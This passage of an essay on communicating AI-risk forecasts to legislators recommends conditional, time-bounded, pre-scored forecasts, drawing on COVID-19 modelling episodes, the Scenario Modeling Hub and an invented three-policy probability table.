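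A forecast's condition should be in the same sentence as its number, because people quote single sentences. Ferguson gave his condition at the hearing on 25 March 2020, but journalists reported "20,000" in a way that made it look like a new estimate. A separate label doesn't solve this, as the reaction to Vallance's slide of 4,000 deaths a day showed. In the text of their November update, Lifland and colleagues put "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" straight after the forecast, but they omit it from the title, where the intelligence explosion looks set to happen "in 2027 After All".

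A projection also needs an end date. On 31 March 2020 the White House presented a range of 100,000 to 240,000 deaths without saying what period it covered, so reporters guessed. Similarly, "a 20% chance of catastrophe" could mean by 2030 or over the next century, and a legislature might respond very differently to each.

Forecasters should say whether they are describing the expected case or the worst case. Britain's "reasonable worst case" was close to a best estimate, so the name may have misled officials. The opposite happened with *AI 2027*, where readers mistook one possible future for the expected one. An AI forecaster who chooses the single most likely year should say so and also give the median.

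Stating in advance what would change the figure also helps. IHME revised its American total every few days and explained the changes afterwards, which made it hard to distinguish new evidence from corrected mistakes. The AI Futures Project's promise to update in both directions is a start, but it doesn't specify what evidence would prompt an update. In August 2026 the group could have written that it would expect automated AI research in 2027 if AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times before the end of the year. Readers could then have seen the November update as the result of that rule rather than a change of opinion.

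The last rule is to publish the scoring method with the forecast. IHME judged its first week of forecasts by the national total, which hid the errors for individual states. The choice of method also affects scores for AI forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported a headline figure of 65%, which they got by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. They disclosed the alternatives and explained why they preferred 65%. Choosing a method in advance would protect forecasters from suspicion that they picked the most convenient result. Publishing the assumptions and data at the same time would do what the statistics regulator asked of Vallance.

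Lifland's April 2025 forecast, rewritten to follow the first three rules, reads: "If nobody deliberately slows AI development and no catastrophe or supply disruption interferes, I think there is an even chance of a superhuman coder by 2030, and a one in ten chance that it arrives before 2026 or so." It takes about ten seconds to read aloud. Committees could ask witnesses to include such a sentence in their written evidence, with a note on what would change the figure and how to score the forecast. Members could then repeat the number and its condition to the witness, which is how Greg Clark's mistakes about intensive care came to light.

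### The Scenario Modeling Hub as a working method

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub already followed most of these rules. For each round, its organisers usually defined four scenarios by combining two possibilities for one uncertain factor, such as how many people would get vaccinated, with two for another, such as how easily a new variant would spread. Several teams then ran their own models on the same scenarios, and the hub combined the results for each scenario separately.

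This arrangement separates two kinds of disagreement. Teams that give different numbers for the same scenario disagree about how the epidemic works, while teams that give similar numbers but expect different outcomes disagree about which scenario will happen. The list of individual estimates of AI catastrophe mixes the two.

The hub's record supports its method but also gives reason for caution about its numbers. In the evaluation by Howerton and colleagues, the combined intervals contained the outcome about twice as often as a typical single model's did, but missed it about four times as often as they should have. New variants also made scenarios out of date within months, so the organisers had to keep writing new ones.

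An AI version could combine two policies, such as a 90-day waiting period or none, with two rates of growth in computing power. Teams would project outcomes that can be measured within six months, such as the length of tasks AI agents can complete or the share of research tasks they finish without help. An independent body would then score the projections for the scenario closest to what happened.

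A forecasting hub for AI would have to include teams that disagree about the mechanism, such as Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project. Five groups using the same model would produce a narrow range of forecasts that looked reassuring but reflected only their shared assumptions. No scoring system can test a projected catastrophe before it happens, but a hub could show legislators which teams forecast the next six months most accurately. That record would be weaker evidence about the next ten years, but better evidence than a team's reputation.

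### An invented example with three policies

Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance of a serious AI disaster under each of three policies a country might follow over the next ten years. All the numbers here are invented.

| Policy | Probability of the policy | Chance of disaster under it | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limits and an international agreement | 0.3 | 5% | 1.5% |
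| Mandatory testing only | 0.5 | 15% | 7.5% |
| No new rules | 0.2 | 40% | 8% |
| Overall | 1.0 | | 17% |

The headline "expert sees 40% chance of AI disaster" would be misleading, because 40% is the expert's estimate under the least likely policy. The expert's overall estimate is 17%. The figure of 510,000 deaths was misrepresented in the same way.

A legislator needs more than the 17%, though, because it includes the forecaster's guess about how the legislature will vote. A member who hears only this overall figure can't tell from it whether their vote matters.

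With the separate figures, legislators can work out how much their vote changes the chance of disaster. If they adopt the strict limits and the limits come into force, the chance is 5%. If they reject them and the other two policies keep their relative odds, the chance is (0.5 × 15% + 0.2 × 40%) ÷ 0.7, or about 22%. The strict limits therefore lower the chance by about 17 percentage points, which legislators could not have calculated from either the 40% or the overall figure alone.

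The separate figures also show where experts disagree. A second forecaster might accept every chance of disaster in the table but be more pessimistic about politics, giving the three policies probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Their overall chance of disaster would then be 29%. If the two forecasters reported only their overall figures, they would seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is, when they differ only about what politicians will do.

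The chance of disaster under a policy must describe what would happen if the legislature chose that policy now, rather than how likely disaster is in the circumstances in which legislatures usually choose it. If countries mostly adopt strict limits after a frightening accident, disasters may be common under strict limits even though the limits prevent some. Legislators should ask witnesses which of these two probabilities they have estimated.

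A successful warning changes the weights. If the 40% figure frightens the legislature into passing strict limits and no disaster follows, that outcome does not refute the projection, just as Britain's lockdown did not refute the projection of 510,000 deaths. Publishing all three figures beforehand makes this easier to explain.

### Whether caveats blunt a warning

The obvious objection is that people don't act on tables. In 2020, a single frightening range seems to have helped persuade Trump to drop his plan to reopen by Easter. *AI 2027* reached the vice president as a vivid story with a date, and its supplement full of intervals probably would not have reached him on its own. If the danger is real and close, it might be worth losing some accuracy to get attention in time.

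In survey experiments, Kreps and Kriner found some evidence that a confident number helps, but also that a later reversal can undo the gain. AI forecasters are especially exposed to this risk because they revise their dates by years. By the time the AI Futures Project had its most urgent message, in November 2026, newspapers had already reported that its best-known member was backing down. This can't have helped the group, though nobody has measured the harm.

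The objection also treats conditions as caveats. A caveat such as "It might be 40%, but we are very unsure" does weaken a warning, but a conditional forecast such as "It is 40% if you do nothing and 5% if you pass this bill" gives a legislator a reason to act. In March 2020, the most persuasive part of Imperial's projections should have been the gap between 510,000 deaths with no intervention and the totals under suppression, which is lost when either figure is quoted alone.

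A witness who lists twenty assumptions will lose the committee's attention, so the spoken answer should include the one or two that would change the forecast most, and the rest can go in writing. Stories can get people to think about a possibility they would otherwise ignore, but once committee members are deciding how to vote, they need to know the chance of disaster under each option.
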